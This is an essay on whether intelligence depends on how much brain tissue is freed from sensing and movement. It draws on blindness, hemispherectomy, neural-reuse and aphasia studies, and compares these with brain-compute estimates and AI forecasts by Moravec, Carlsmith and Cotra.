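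An active region may not be doing anything useful, so researchers have also disrupted it. In 1997 Cohen and colleagues applied magnetic pulses through the skull to briefly disturb the cortex underneath. Pulses over the visual cortex caused people blind from an early age to make mistakes reading Braille, but had no such effect on sighted people identifying raised letters by touch. In 2004 Amedi and colleagues found that similar pulses made blind people worse at thinking of a verb to go with a noun. Most of the extra mistakes were errors of meaning, so the pulses had not just interfered with hearing or speech.

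Stronger evidence comes from a woman, blind from birth and a skilled Braille reader, who had strokes on both sides of her visual cortex. Doctors reported in 2000 that she could still feel the dots but could no longer read them.

The age at which people lose their sight also matters. When Cohen's group repeated the experiment on people who had gone blind after about age 14, the pulses did not disrupt their Braille reading.

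### Are blind people better at thinking?

People born blind do better than sighted people at some tasks. In 2004 Gougoux and colleagues found that people who went blind early in life were better at judging whether a pitch was rising or falling, but people who went blind later were not. In 2022 Arcos and colleagues compared 20 people born blind with 22 sighted people of similar age and education. The blind group remembered longer strings of letters, forwards and backwards, and even when they had to solve equations in between. Their advantage was smaller for meaningless sounds, so they didn't just have a better memory for all sounds.

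Amedi and colleagues reported in 2003 that blind people with more activity in the visual cortex also tended to have better verbal memory. That activity might improve memory, but practice could also explain the advantage, because blind people rely on memory all day, for instance to keep track of where they put things. Practice could also raise activity in the visual cortex, so the activity could be a result of good memory rather than its cause.

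There is no good evidence that losing a sense raises general intelligence. In 1967 the psychologist M. H. Tillman compared blind and sighted children on the verbal half of a standard intelligence test. The blind children did about as well on arithmetic, general knowledge and vocabulary, but worse at explaining everyday situations and saying how two things are alike. Such comparisons are hard to interpret because blind people can't take the visual half of the test, some have other disabilities with the same cause as their blindness, and schools may have served them badly. A gain of a few points could easily go unnoticed.

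A large gain would be easier to detect. Ribeiro and colleagues studied one hemisphere and found that a third of its cortical neurons were in the region at the back, which includes the main visual area. If losing sight made even half of these available for reasoning, we might expect blind people to be noticeably better at reasoning in general. But their advantages are mostly in hearing, touch and verbal memory, which they use in place of sight.

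### Takeover or existing connections?

The neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer argued in *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023) that the visual cortex of blind people hasn't taken on a new function. Researchers usually label a patch of cortex by what it responds to most strongly, so a patch that responds strongly to sight and weakly to touch is called "visual". If a person loses sight, the weak response to touch becomes the strongest one left, and the patch seems to have changed function even if touch signals were reaching it all along. Practice can then strengthen those signals. Makin and Krakauer say that even in early development, the region can only do more of what its circuits could already do.

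In 2023 Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues found that spoken language activates the primary visual cortex in sighted people. If this connection between language and the visual cortex exists in everyone, blindness doesn't have to create it.

Bedny had argued the opposite in 2017. She thinks the cortex is "pluripotent" at birth, meaning that the same tissue can develop very different functions depending on the signals it receives. Seeing edges and colours seems to have little in common with following a sentence or solving an equation, so those responses seem unlikely to come from strengthening an old function. Makin and Krakauer could reply that a region may receive signals about a sentence without contributing to understanding it. The magnetic pulses and the woman's stroke suggest that it does contribute, at least to reading Braille and choosing words.

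Bedny's group later compared resting brain activity in 30 blind adults, 50 sighted adults and 475 infants. In blind adults, activity in the visual cortex rose and fell more closely with activity in the prefrontal cortex than with activity in the areas for hearing and touch. In sighted adults it was the other way round. The infants' secondary visual areas were more like those of the blind adults than those of the sighted adults. This supports part of each position, because the link with the prefrontal cortex is there from the start, as Makin and Krakauer would expect, but experience then has a large effect on which areas the visual cortex works with.

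The dispute affects how blind people's ordinary scores bear on the allocation view. If Makin and Krakauer are right, most of the visual cortex never became available for thought, so we can learn little from those scores about what extra capacity would do. If Bedny is right, a large area of cortex helped process language and arithmetic without noticeably raising general intelligence, which would be evidence that the amount of tissue given to thought isn't what limits intelligence.

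### Living with one hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect a hemisphere of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy. If intelligence depended strictly on the amount of cortex, losing half of it should be devastating.

Most of these children can walk and talk after the operation, and some go on to hold jobs. Pulsifer and colleagues followed 71 children who had the operation and reported in 2004 that IQ changed by less than 15 points in 34 of the 53 they could compare. This doesn't show that half a cortex is as good as a whole one, because many of the children had low scores before the operation, the hemisphere they lost was already badly damaged, and its seizures had been disrupting the healthy one. Results also depended heavily on the cause of the epilepsy, and children whose brains had formed abnormally did worst.

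The losses are clearest in sensing and movement. People who have had the operation can't see half of the scene before them and have little use of the fingers on the side opposite the missing hemisphere. The losses in thinking and recognition are subtler. In 2022 Granovetter and colleagues tested people who had lost a hemisphere in childhood on recognising words, which normally depends more on the left side, and faces, which depends more on the right. The participants averaged over 80% on both, whichever hemisphere remained, but did worse than people with two.

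The researchers suggested that the two abilities may have competed for space in the one remaining hemisphere, an effect they call neural crowding. Lidzba and colleagues had found signs of this in 2006 in a small group of people whose left hemisphere was damaged around birth. The more their language had moved to the right hemisphere, the worse they did on visual and spatial tasks. This is some of the best evidence in people that abilities compete for brain tissue, though it comes from brains that had lost a lot of tissue.

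### Can a developed brain test a claim about evolution?

The commenter who asked whether blind people are more intelligent also noted that the brain may not be flexible enough for a blind person to be equivalent to a member of a species that evolved without sight. A blind person's genes still build a visual cortex, with cell layers and long-range connections that suit vision. Evolution could change those connections, or build fewer visual neurons and more of another kind. It could also save the energy that visual tissue uses, as it has in cavefish, whereas the visual cortex of a person born blind still uses plenty of glucose.

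How early the change happens matters a lot. In 2009 Muckli and colleagues described a ten-year-old girl whose right hemisphere had stopped developing in the first weeks of pregnancy. Unlike people who lose a hemisphere to surgery, she could see almost normally on both sides, because nerve fibres that would have gone to the missing hemisphere had grown into the other one and formed a map there. If a few months or years of development can make that much difference, thousands of generations of selection could presumably do much more.

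Studies of blindness could therefore support the allocation view more strongly than they can count against it. If people born blind were much more intelligent, that would be strong evidence that freeing cortex from the senses is enough. They show no general gain, which is evidence against the simplest version of the view, in which any spare tissue adds intelligence. But this provides little evidence about a brain that had evolved to use the space for something else.

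## Can thinking be separated from sensing and moving?

The allocation view depends on at least a rough division of neural tissue into tissue for sensing, moving and thinking. Without one, we couldn't argue that a blind person has spare visual cortex, or that a whale's body uses up part of its brain. Triki, van Schaik and Bshary made such a division explicit in 2024. They proposed that fish, reptiles, birds and mammals may have similar amounts of cognition, and that their brains differ in size largely because some animals need much more tissue for sensing and moving. Barton and Barrett agree that sensing and moving explain much of the difference in brain size, but they don't think anyone can isolate cognition by subtracting them.

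### Where does seeing end and thinking begin?

Their argument starts from the usual definition of cognition in animal psychology, in which an animal thinks by forming internal representations of things that aren't present and manipulating them to solve a problem. On this account, the senses only supply the input and the muscles only carry out the result, so a crow and an ape could have the same thought despite their different bodies.

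If thinking could be separated from sensing and moving, there should be a point in the brain where input ends and thinking begins. Barton and Barrett look for one in the primate visual system. Signals from the eyes spread from the back of the brain into the temporal, parietal and frontal cortex. The later visual areas help guide movement and also serve attention, working memory and number processing, so calling them either visual or cognitive seems arbitrary. Barton and Barrett conclude that control of the body is part of cognition, and that even someone sitting still and thinking uses the systems that guide actions and predict their results.

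The anatomy is a serious problem for the idea that association cortex is the part of the brain left over for thought. But brain areas can still differ in what they do without a sharp boundary between them. The primary visual cortex of a sighted person does far more for sight than for arithmetic, and an area further along might do some of each. The allocation view could still be right if the shares are a matter of degree, although nobody knows how to measure them.

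Behaviour is just as hard to divide into thinking, sensing and moving. Garcia-Pelegrin and colleagues performed sleight-of-hand tricks for three species of monkey, and the monkeys' reactions depended on how opposable their thumbs were. Jelbert, Taylor and Gray found that after training to follow a human hand, New Caledonian crows did better on the A-not-B task, which MacLean and colleagues had used to measure self-control. The results fit two readings. Barton and Barrett would say that how an animal sees and moves is part of how it thinks. A defender of the usual definition would say that the training removed an obstacle and let the crows show self-control they already had.

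### Do different tasks use the same tissue?

Anderson's *Neural reuse* argues that circuits which evolved or developed for one purpose commonly take on others, often without losing the first. *Neural Reuse in the Evolution and Development of the Brain* (Anderson and Penner-Wilger, 2013) reports an analysis of 1,138 tasks from brain-scanning experiments, in 11 domains that included vision, emotion, reasoning and carrying out actions. With the brain divided into 78 regions, the average region was active in 95 tasks from 9 domains.

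They also compared the regions that different domains use. Their overlap score is twice the number of shared regions divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes, so two sets of 50 regions that share 30 score 0.6. The average score was 0.6, compared with 0.5 for random networks of the same size. The links between regions that tend to be active together overlapped much less, at 0.09, below the 0.14 expected by chance. Different kinds of task therefore seem to use many of the same regions in different combinations.

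Sharing neurons on this scale would reduce how many a brain could free by giving up an ability. If movement and reasoning each needed 10 billion neurons and shared 6 billion of them, a brain that no longer had to control movement could free only 4 billion, because reasoning would still need the other 6 billion.

However, if the cortex has 16 billion neurons, each region in this analysis contains about 200 million, so two tasks could use different neurons in the same region. When researchers divided the brain into 1,054 regions, those with enough data were active in an average of 5 domains, although smaller regions also appear in fewer experiments, which could lower the average. The commentary *Reuse in the brain and elsewhere* (2010) questions whether reuse is a fundamental principle and suggests that separate causes may have produced similar-looking results.

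Studies that locate brain areas separately in each person find sharper divisions, at least between language and reasoning. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) describes a language network in the left frontal and temporal cortex that responds to spoken, written and signed sentences. It doesn't respond to arithmetic or to working out what somebody else believes. Arithmetic activates the multiple-demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas that are active during many kinds of difficult task.

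Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) extended this to logic in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*. In one task, people saw a list such as 5, 7 turn into 7, 5, 7 and had to work out the rule. In another, they judged whether a conclusion followed from two premises. The language network responded over four times as strongly to language as to finding a rule, and it did not respond detectably more to harder deductions than to easier ones.

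The same researchers tested two people with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. Their aphasia was so severe that they struggled to tell who had splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin". One worked out 19 of 25 rules and the other 39 of 40, about as well as people without brain damage. Their scores on a matrix-reasoning test were equivalent to IQs of about 135 and 127. Two cases are enough to show that an adult can reason well with very little grammar. Both people lost their language as adults, so their results don't show whether a child needs language to learn to reason.

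Some researchers still give language a larger role in thinking. Hino, Umejima and colleagues (2025), in *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought*, consider language critical to conscious thinking and scanned native signers to look for what it shares with reasoning. But a brain area that is active during both need not be essential to both. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* reports that the language network is active when people interpret pictures of events, but that people can interpret them without it.

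The evidence on language makes it hard to believe that every part of the brain does a bit of everything, but it doesn't show that thought happens in a single region. In experiments by Kean and colleagues, finding rules and solving matrices used the multiple-demand network, while deduction used other frontal and parietal areas. *Animacy semantic network supports causal inferences about illness* found that inferring the cause of an illness relied on neither the language network nor the frontal and parietal network for logical reasoning. Evidence that reasoning is separate from language also doesn't show that it is separate from sight or movement.

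### Did thought evolve from the control of movement?

People who say that thought is bodily may mean that it evolved from the control of movement, that it develops in each child through having a body, or that it needs a body to operate. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, thought could have evolved from the control of movement and still operate without a body, just as writing began partly as a way to keep accounts but can be used for novels.

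Barton and Barrett's best evidence about evolution is that complex, centralised brains arose separately in vertebrates, in arthropods such as insects, and in the group that includes octopuses. All three lineages also evolved complex movement. We would expect this if brains became complex in order to control bodies, though three cases can't rule out another cause. In apes, too, the cerebellum, which contributes to both movement and thought, expanded rapidly relative to the cortex.

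The human brain may preserve traces of this history. Since the 1930s, textbooks have shown the motor strip, the band of cortex that sends commands to the muscles, as a continuous map of the body from foot to face. *A somato-cognitive action network alternates with effector regions in motor cortex* (Gordon, Chauvin and colleagues, 2023) found that three zones on each side of the brain interrupt this map, alternating with the areas for the foot, hand and mouth. The pattern appeared in seven adults, each scanned for 3 to 30 hours, and in averages from thousands of people.

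These zones are strongly linked to one another and to a network that helps people act on their goals. Two participants also did a task in which a grey symbol showed which hand or foot movements to prepare, then turned green when it was time to move. The zones were more active during preparation than during movement, while the foot, hand and mouth areas were not. Sadiq and Waugh (2026), in *Spatial and Functional Organization of the Somato-Cognitive Action Network*, found a similar pattern, in which the response to the cue was 3.4 times as large as the response during movement.

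Gordon and colleagues suggest that some high-level control of behaviour may derive from the coordination of movement. They found likely counterparts of two of the zones in macaques, so the arrangement is probably older than humans. But their participants were planning hand and foot movements a few seconds ahead, which is very different from planning a proof. Scans of living brains also can't show which function evolved first.

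Nearby tissue seems to take part in more abstract tasks. A patch in the left precentral gyrus, the fold that contains the motor strip, is active both when people sense the position of their fingers and when they think about numbers. Anderson and Penner-Wilger found 80 tasks that activated it, of which 60 were cognitive and only 11 involved action. *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning* mentions a proposal that the same fold supports deductions of the form "if there is an A, then there is a B". Anderson and Penner-Wilger point out that such data can't show whether evolution or development produced the overlap. Children might come to link fingers with numbers by counting on their fingers.

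### Does thought develop through a body?

Infants often fail the A-not-B task by reaching for a toy's old hiding place. Barton and Barrett describe experiments in which infants who would otherwise fail could pass if researchers put weights on their arms during part of the test, or stood them up instead of sitting them down. They argue that these changes shouldn't matter if the test measures a stable idea of the object in the infant's head. But an infant might know where the toy is and still repeat a practised reach, and the weights might break the habit. So the experiments show that the test measures movement as well as knowledge, but not that knowledge comes from moving.

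Children who have never been able to move normally provide a better test. In spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease, the motor neurons of the spinal cord die and the muscles waste away. According to *Cognitive impairment in children with 5q-associated spinal muscular atrophy type 1*, children with type 1 never sit unaided, and before treatments existed, most died within two years. Those with type 2 can sit but not stand or walk alone, and type 3 is milder. *Cognitive and neurodevelopmental outcomes in spinal muscular atrophy* (Gnazzo, Pisanò and colleagues, 2026) reviews 23 studies.

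| People tested | Treated? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 96 with types 1 to 3, average age 11 | No | Average IQ of 110 on a matrix test |
| 22 with type 1, median age 5 | No | Median IQ of 120, range 100 to 130 |
| 57 with type 2 or 3, average age 9 | Nearly all | 83% normal or above, 3% mildly disabled |
| 31 with type 1 or diagnosed before symptoms, average age 6 | Yes | 51% normal, 29% intellectually disabled |
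| 20 with type 1, average age 3 | Yes | 55% scored below 85 |

In *Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children*, Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues (2021) tested 22 untreated children with spinal muscular atrophy type 1. All had severe motor impairment from infancy, yet none scored below 100. Normal reasoning can therefore develop in a child who has never crawled or walked.

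The lower scores of treated children are harder to interpret. Treatment keeps alive children who would once have died, so the treated group may include more severe cases. The protein these patients lack also has functions in the brain, so the disease may affect thinking directly. Gnazzo and colleagues add that many tests require quick hands or clear speech, and that disabled children have fewer chances to explore and meet other children. Any of these could lower the scores, so they don't show that thought needs movement to develop.

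The high scores are limited as evidence too. Survivors are not a random sample. *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy* reports that von Gontard and colleagues drew the 96 patients in their study from a group of 261, of whom 128 had died. Children with the disease can also see, hear and feel, and other people can carry them and move things for them. Their scores are evidence that a child doesn't need to walk to learn to reason, but not evidence about a child with no body at all.

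The same patients offer a rough test of the allocation view. If an unused motor system left more tissue for thought, children with type 1 should do better than children with type 3. Von Gontard and colleagues found no difference between the types. Adolescents with the disease had higher verbal IQs than healthy adolescents, but the researchers attributed this to the ways the patients compensated for their disability. The test is weak because only 18 patients had type 1 and because the disease mainly destroys motor neurons in the spinal cord, leaving the motor cortex in place.

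### Does thought need a body to operate?

An adult can think without being able to move. In 1947 the anaesthetist Scott Smith let colleagues paralyse him completely with a drug derived from curare while a machine kept him breathing. Afterwards he could report what they had said and done. Language models are further evidence that thinking does not require a body, since they solve reasoning problems without one, though they learned from text written by people who had bodies.

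Smith's muscles had stopped working, but the parts of his brain that control them had not. Barton and Barrett can therefore say he was still thinking with motor circuits. Some evidence supports them. Researchers have disrupted both finger awareness and number tasks by applying magnetic pulses or electrical currents to the cortex, which suggests that some numerical thinking depends on tissue that also represents the fingers. But a pulse affects many neurons at once, so it might disturb separate circuits that lie side by side.

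Brain damage can also separate making a movement from deciding to make it. Gordon and colleagues note that a typical stroke affecting the motor areas weakens one side of the body, especially the hand or foot, without a general loss of control. Damage to the control regions linked to the planning zones can instead leave people able to move but with little inclination to start. If a brain no longer had a body to run, the areas that control particular muscles would be the easiest to reassign. Removing the planning zones too might impair the ability to pursue a goal.

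## How much of a brain would an artificial system have to match?

A program that only reads and writes text doesn't have to control muscles or process vision. If much of the human brain serves the body, such a program might need far less computing power than a whole brain to reason as well as a person. How much less depends on how much computing a brain does and how much of that computing the program could do without.

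### Scaling up from the retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because researchers understand fairly well what it does. Roughly ten times a second, the retina sends the brain about a million signals about edges and movements. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions to produce one such signal. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) multiplied these numbers to get 1 billion instructions a second for the retina. He took the brain to be 100,000 times as large, which gives 100 trillion instructions a second.

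The estimate depends on whether we scale up from the retina to the brain by neuron count or by volume. The retina has about 100 million neurons and the brain about 86 billion, so by neuron count the brain is 860 times as large, and the estimate drops to under 1 trillion. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that his first version, from the 1980s, used neuron count and came to 10 trillion. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. That is reasonable if larger neurons do more computation, but much of the brain's volume is wiring.

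Moravec also described what is now called Moravec's paradox, that reasoning is easy for computers and perception and movement are hard, while the opposite is true for people. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) explains this by evolution. Our ancestors competed at seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, but long arithmetic is a recent and unnatural trick. A person doing it uses tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second. If the same brain were rewired into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, it would do a trillion a second, a million times more than an early computer. *Ripples and Puddles* compares calculation to small ripples on a deep, turbulent pool, and notes that ripples are easier to make in a shallow pan.

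If he is right, a reasoning machine could have to match only a small part of a brain. But arithmetic is an unusually favourable example. A pocket calculator beats any person at it, while the early AI programs that reasoned well did so only in very narrow areas. The long history of vision is also evidence that our eyes and brains are good at seeing, but not of how much computing a machine would need to see in a different way.

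### Did the forecasters leave out the body?

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts on behalf of the funder Open Philanthropy. He measured computing power in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), which are additions, multiplications and similar steps on numbers stored with a fixed number of digits. His main method counts signals arriving at synapses:

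operations per second = synapses × signals per synapse per second × operations per signal

The low estimate is 10^13 FLOP/s, from 10^14 synapses × 0.1 signals per second × 1 operation per signal. The high estimate is 10^17, from 10^15 × 1 × 100. Carlsmith thought 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough, given the right software, and saw a less than 10% chance that a machine would need more than 10^21. He compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an existing bridge. That many bricks are enough to build a bridge, but fewer might be too.

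One result suggests a much higher number. In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial network to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron, and the network needed seven layers to do it accurately. Running a network like that for every neuron in the brain would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence, partly because imitating a component in detail can take far more computing than the component contributes. For example, counting one operation per transistor per clock cycle in a V100 graphics chip gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times more than the roughly 10^14 FLOP/s the chip delivers.

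Carlsmith made no general deduction for sensing and movement. Where a task needs a body, he counted whatever the brain contributes to it. He considered leaving out the cerebellum, which has 80% of the brain's neurons, but doubted that this would justify cutting the estimate by the same share. The cerebellum has perhaps 5% of the brain's synapses, so leaving it out would cut an estimate based on synapses by only that much.

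His colleague Ajeya Cotra used his analysis in a 2020 forecast of when AI would match people. She estimated the training compute required, which is the total calculation used to fit a network to data and is far larger than the calculation needed to use the network afterwards. Her estimate was a weighted average of several guesses, or "biological anchors". One was the computing done by every animal brain in evolutionary history. The forecast centred on the 2050s.

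Cotra doesn't seem to have subtracted anything for the body either. In a passage quoted in Scott Alexander's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), she suggests that an advanced system may need progress on vision, language and motor control as partly separate problems. She also adjusted her estimate upward by assuming that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain. David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter quoted in *Open Thread 422*, objects that she took this number largely from comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, whatever the state of machine learning.

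Deducting the part of the brain that serves the body would have changed Cotra's forecast date very little. Her forecast depends on effective compute, which is available computing power multiplied by improvements in algorithms. According to Alexander, she and a later forecaster, Tom Davidson, expected effective compute to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it has grown by a factor of about 10.7. The table shows how much earlier a system would arrive if it needed less training.

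| Reduction in training needed | Growth of 3.6 times a year | Growth of 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 6 months earlier | 3 months earlier |
| Nine-tenths | 1.8 years earlier | 1 year earlier |
| 99% | 3.6 years earlier | 1.9 years earlier |

The last row could apply if reasoning used only a tenth of the brain and a network a tenth of the size also needed a tenth of the data. Even then, deducting the rest of the brain matters less than getting the growth rate right. It would matter more for running costs, because the smaller network would cost roughly a tenth as much to run for as long as anyone used it.

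### Subtracting the senses

The forum essay *Are big brains for processing sensory input?* argues by elimination that much of a big brain is probably for processing sensory data. A blue whale hardly has limbs, so it can't need its huge brain for fine movement. It doesn't seem to need great intelligence, and a thicker skull would protect it from injury more efficiently than spare brain tissue. The only other use the author could think of was sensory processing. A commenter wrote that the usual estimate of the processing power needed to replicate human intelligence is about a brain's worth, but that if the essay is right, it should be a lot less, particularly for text-based AI systems.

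The essay's anatomical evidence was wrong. Its author noted that elephants have an extremely keen sense of smell and a giant cerebellum, and claimed that the cerebellum handles smell. The piriform cortex handles smell, and it belongs to the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain. The author admitted misreading "cerebrum" as "cerebellum".

The process of elimination also left out two well-supported explanations. Large animals have bulkier neurons, and they can supply enough energy for more brain tissue. A whale's brain could therefore be large without doing a huge amount of sensory processing.

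For an artificial system, the human brain matters more than the whale's. By rough estimates, vision takes up about 30% of the human cortex and hearing about 7%. If touch, smell and the control of movement brought the total to half, leaving out all five functions would halve the computing needed, a small change next to the ten-thousandfold range in Carlsmith's estimates. The reduction would be smaller if, as Barton and Barrett argue, the later visual areas are also used for memory and number.

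Another commenter pointed out that in machine learning, information from one sense often improves performance on another, so a system without senses might also lose something useful. But a text-only system still benefits indirectly from perception, because it learns from what people observed and thought worth writing down.

### A smaller body instead of a bigger brain

The cognitive scientist Mark Changizi made a related proposal in Science 2.0, writing about two projects that aimed to build big brains. The Blue Brain Project set out to simulate a mammal's brain in detail, and SyNAPSE, led by IBM, set out to build brain-like computers. Changizi thought that aiming for size made their task needlessly hard, because a larger brain needs more folds, areas and wiring to stay connected. He argued that the encephalization quotient (EQ) predicts a mammal's intelligence better than brain size does,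 so an engineer could raise intelligence by shrinking the body instead of enlarging the brain.

EQ can't support this proposal, because it predicts ability poorly among primates and rises when the body shrinks even if the brain stays the same. A smaller body would help only if it left the brain with less to do and the brain could use the freed tissue for something else. Changizi acknowledges that nobody knows how body size affects brain function, so we can't assume that shrinking an animal's body would make it more intelligent.

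He also asks what would count as an AI's body. A program has no body mass to put into the formula. If its "body" means the cameras, microphones and motors it has to handle, the proposal becomes the allocation view, and the question is how much of the network those jobs use up.

### Counting parameters area by area

Besides computing speed, we can compare the number of synapses in a brain with the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that an artificial network learns. In a 2022 estimate, this comparison was made separately for different areas of the brain, on the reasonable grounds that a language model should have to match only the areas that handle language.

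One estimate counted the two classic language areas, Broca's and Wernicke's, as 3 of the about 50 areas on the standard map of the cortex, or 6%. It assumed 1,000 synapses per neuron and one parameter per synapse, and concluded that the brain devotes 400 to 700 billion parameters to language. Google's PaLM, one of the largest language models of the time, had 540 billion, so the estimate implied that language models had already reached roughly human scale.

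The estimate should be somewhat higher. Six per cent of 16 billion cortical neurons is 0.96 billion, which at 1,000 synapses each gives 960 billion synapses. But 1,000 synapses per neuron is low, and the average may be closer to 9,000. The table recalculates the estimate with both synapse counts and compares the results with systems from 2022.

| | Share of cortex | With 1,000 synapses per neuron | With 9,000 | Parameters in an artificial system |
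|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language areas | 6% | 1.0 trillion | 8.6 trillion | 540 billion (PaLM) |
| Hearing | 7% | 1.1 trillion | 10 trillion | 1–2 billion (Whisper, which transcribes speech) |
| Vision | 30% | 4.8 trillion | 43 trillion | 0.9 billion (Stable Diffusion, which makes images) |
| Whole cortex | 100% | 16 trillion | 144 trillion | – |

The language areas are about twice the size of PaLM if there are 1,000 synapses per neuron, and 16 times its size if there are 9,000. The table is also based on the assumption that all cortical areas are equally large and dense, but they differ in both size and density.

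The match between brain and machine is poor for the senses. Whisper transcribed speech about as well as a person with less than a five-hundredth of the parameters in the lower estimate for hearing. Stable Diffusion had about a five-thousandth of the number estimated for vision. Artificial networks may be much more efficient at perception. Many image networks, for example, apply the same parameters at every point in a picture, whereas the brain needs separate synapses for each point. Or the brain may need more synapses because it does more than these models. Whisper doesn't have to work out where a sound came from, and an image generator doesn't have to guide a hand through a moving scene.

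Even the match for language may be a coincidence. Language models also do arithmetic, write programs and solve logic puzzles, so their human counterpart would have to include the frontal and parietal areas that people use for those tasks, as well as the language network. Broca's area also helps control speech movements, and a text model has no need for this.

The assumption of one parameter per synapse could be wrong in either direction. Synapses are noisy and can hold only a limited number of distinguishable strengths. Moravec allowed one byte for each, a quarter of the size of a standard 32-bit parameter. On the other hand, a synapse can change over both seconds and years, and the branches of a neuron may combine signals in ways that one number per synapse can't describe. A trillion-parameter network has far fewer adjustable connections than a human cortex, but we can't work out from that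 difference how much less it can do.

### Did humans get a bigger brain or a better algorithm?

If organisation matters enough, we cannot work out what a machine needs by counting synapses or operations. Yudkowsky uses human evolution to argue for something close to this. The human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. He thinks that if a fourfold enlargement had been enough to turn *Australopithecus* into a human, the change would have taken much less time, because evolution can change the size of an organ quickly. He concludes that most of the difference is almost certainly algorithmic, in how the brain processes information.

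Yudkowsky then asks why the brain grew at all if its algorithms were improving. Suppose a mutation let the brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If extra thinking was of little use, evolution should have kept the work the same and shrunk the brain. Instead, our ancestors' brains grew and used more energy. Evolution tends to equalise the returns on different uses of energy, so he infers that better algorithms raised the return on brain tissue. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on lighting.

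A simple model shows that a growing brain is compatible with diminishing returns, provided they don't diminish too sharply. Let *x* be the amount of brain tissue, *e* the work each unit does and *p* the burden each unit places on the animal. If the benefit of thinking is √(*e* × *x*), then benefit minus total burden is greatest when *x* = *e*/(4*p*²). Doubling the efficiency of the tissue therefore doubles the best brain size, as Yudkowsky would expect, even though each extra unit helps less than the one before.

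But making brain tissue easier to sustain has an even larger effect in this model. If *p* falls by half, the best brain size quadruples even if the algorithm doesn't improve. A richer diet could have lowered *p* for our ancestors. Thinking might also have become more valuable because they lived in larger groups or depended more on tools. The growth of the human brain is therefore good evidence that extra tissue was worth having, but weak evidence that better algorithms were the reason.

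The argument from time has a similar problem. A brain would quadruple in size in fewer than 100 generations if it grew at half the rate at which the guppies bred for large and small brains diverged. Our ancestors had about 200,000 generations in 5 million years. But human brains may have grown slowly because they used so much energy or made birth difficult, rather than because better algorithms had to evolve first.

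People who see the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain draw the opposite conclusion from the same stretch of time. They think it was too short for evolution to redesign the cortex, so evolution must mostly have added copies of circuits that other primates already had. Herculano-Houzel's neuron counts fit this, but counting neurons can't reveal a change in how they connect or learn. Nobody has calculated how long either a redesign or an enlargement should take, so the timescale doesn't settle the dispute.

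Differences between individual brains may explain only part of the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Yudkowsky points out that humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees and communicate much better, so judging by the Moon landing overstates the difference between one human brain and one chimpanzee brain. Anatomically modern humans had brains about as large as ours but lived for most of their history without writing or farming. Much of what people can now do comes from knowledge that others worked out and passed on. An artificial system that learns from text gets much of that knowledge without rediscovering it, so it could match educated people with less than a brain's capacity.

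Yudkowsky concludes that forecasting AI from the growth of computing power alone is pointless, because better algorithms keep changing what a given amount of hardware can do. If he is right, there is no fixed number of operations at which a machine matches a person.

### The forecasts in late 2026

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) predicted that cheap machines would have enough computing power to match the human brain in the 2020s. The hardware arrived roughly when he expected. Carlsmith notes that by 2020 a single V100 chip, costing about $10,000, could do some 10^14 operations a second, close to Moravec's figure for the brain.

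The abilities came in a different order from the one Moravec planned. He expected robots with lizard-like minds to do almost any simple chore by about 2010. Mouse-like robots would then learn from experience, monkey-like ones would rehearse actions in a mental simulation, and only the human-like generation would reason abstractly. He thought a reasoning program's symbols would mean nothing without such a simulation to connect them to the physical world. Language models instead learned to reason from text, while robots that can do most household chores are still largely demonstrations.

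This fits Moravec's paradox better than it fits his plan. But computing power may not be the main reason robots are behind. The internet supplied trillions of words to learn from, but no comparable data on the forces and movements of a hand. Machines also became good at recognising images and speech well before they could reason about a wide range of subjects, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that all perception needs more computing than thought.

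Carlsmith's examples of tasks that a brain can do include solving a complex software problem within an hour and getting a perfect score on the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for students. AI systems now routinely handle hour-long software problems, and in mathematics they have moved beyond competitions to research. In February 2026, Alexander wrote that AI systems were about to reach tasks that take a person a day. They now often finish software tasks at least that long.

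Cotra's date looks too late, mainly because algorithms improved faster than she assumed. She expected them to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, a figure she took largely from progress on one old image-recognition task. Alexander reports that the actual rate was about 3.0. Over six years, efficiency would grow about 5-fold at her rate and about 730-fold at the rate Alexander reports, so the computing needed to reach a given ability fell far more than she expected. When John Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's version of the model, its forecast moved from 2043 to 2030. This supports Yudkowsky's point that the threshold moves, although Cotra's basic method of tracking effective compute has worked well.

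For work with text, a machine can now run on much less computation than Carlsmith estimated would be needed to match the brain. Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, less than 1% of the number of synapses in a human cortex. It uses 32 billion of them for each token, a word or part of a word, at about two operations per parameter. Writing ten tokens a second, faster than people speak, therefore takes roughly 6 × 10^11 FLOP/s, about a fifteenth of Carlsmith's lowest estimate. The model writes code capably, though well below the level of the strongest systems of late 2026.

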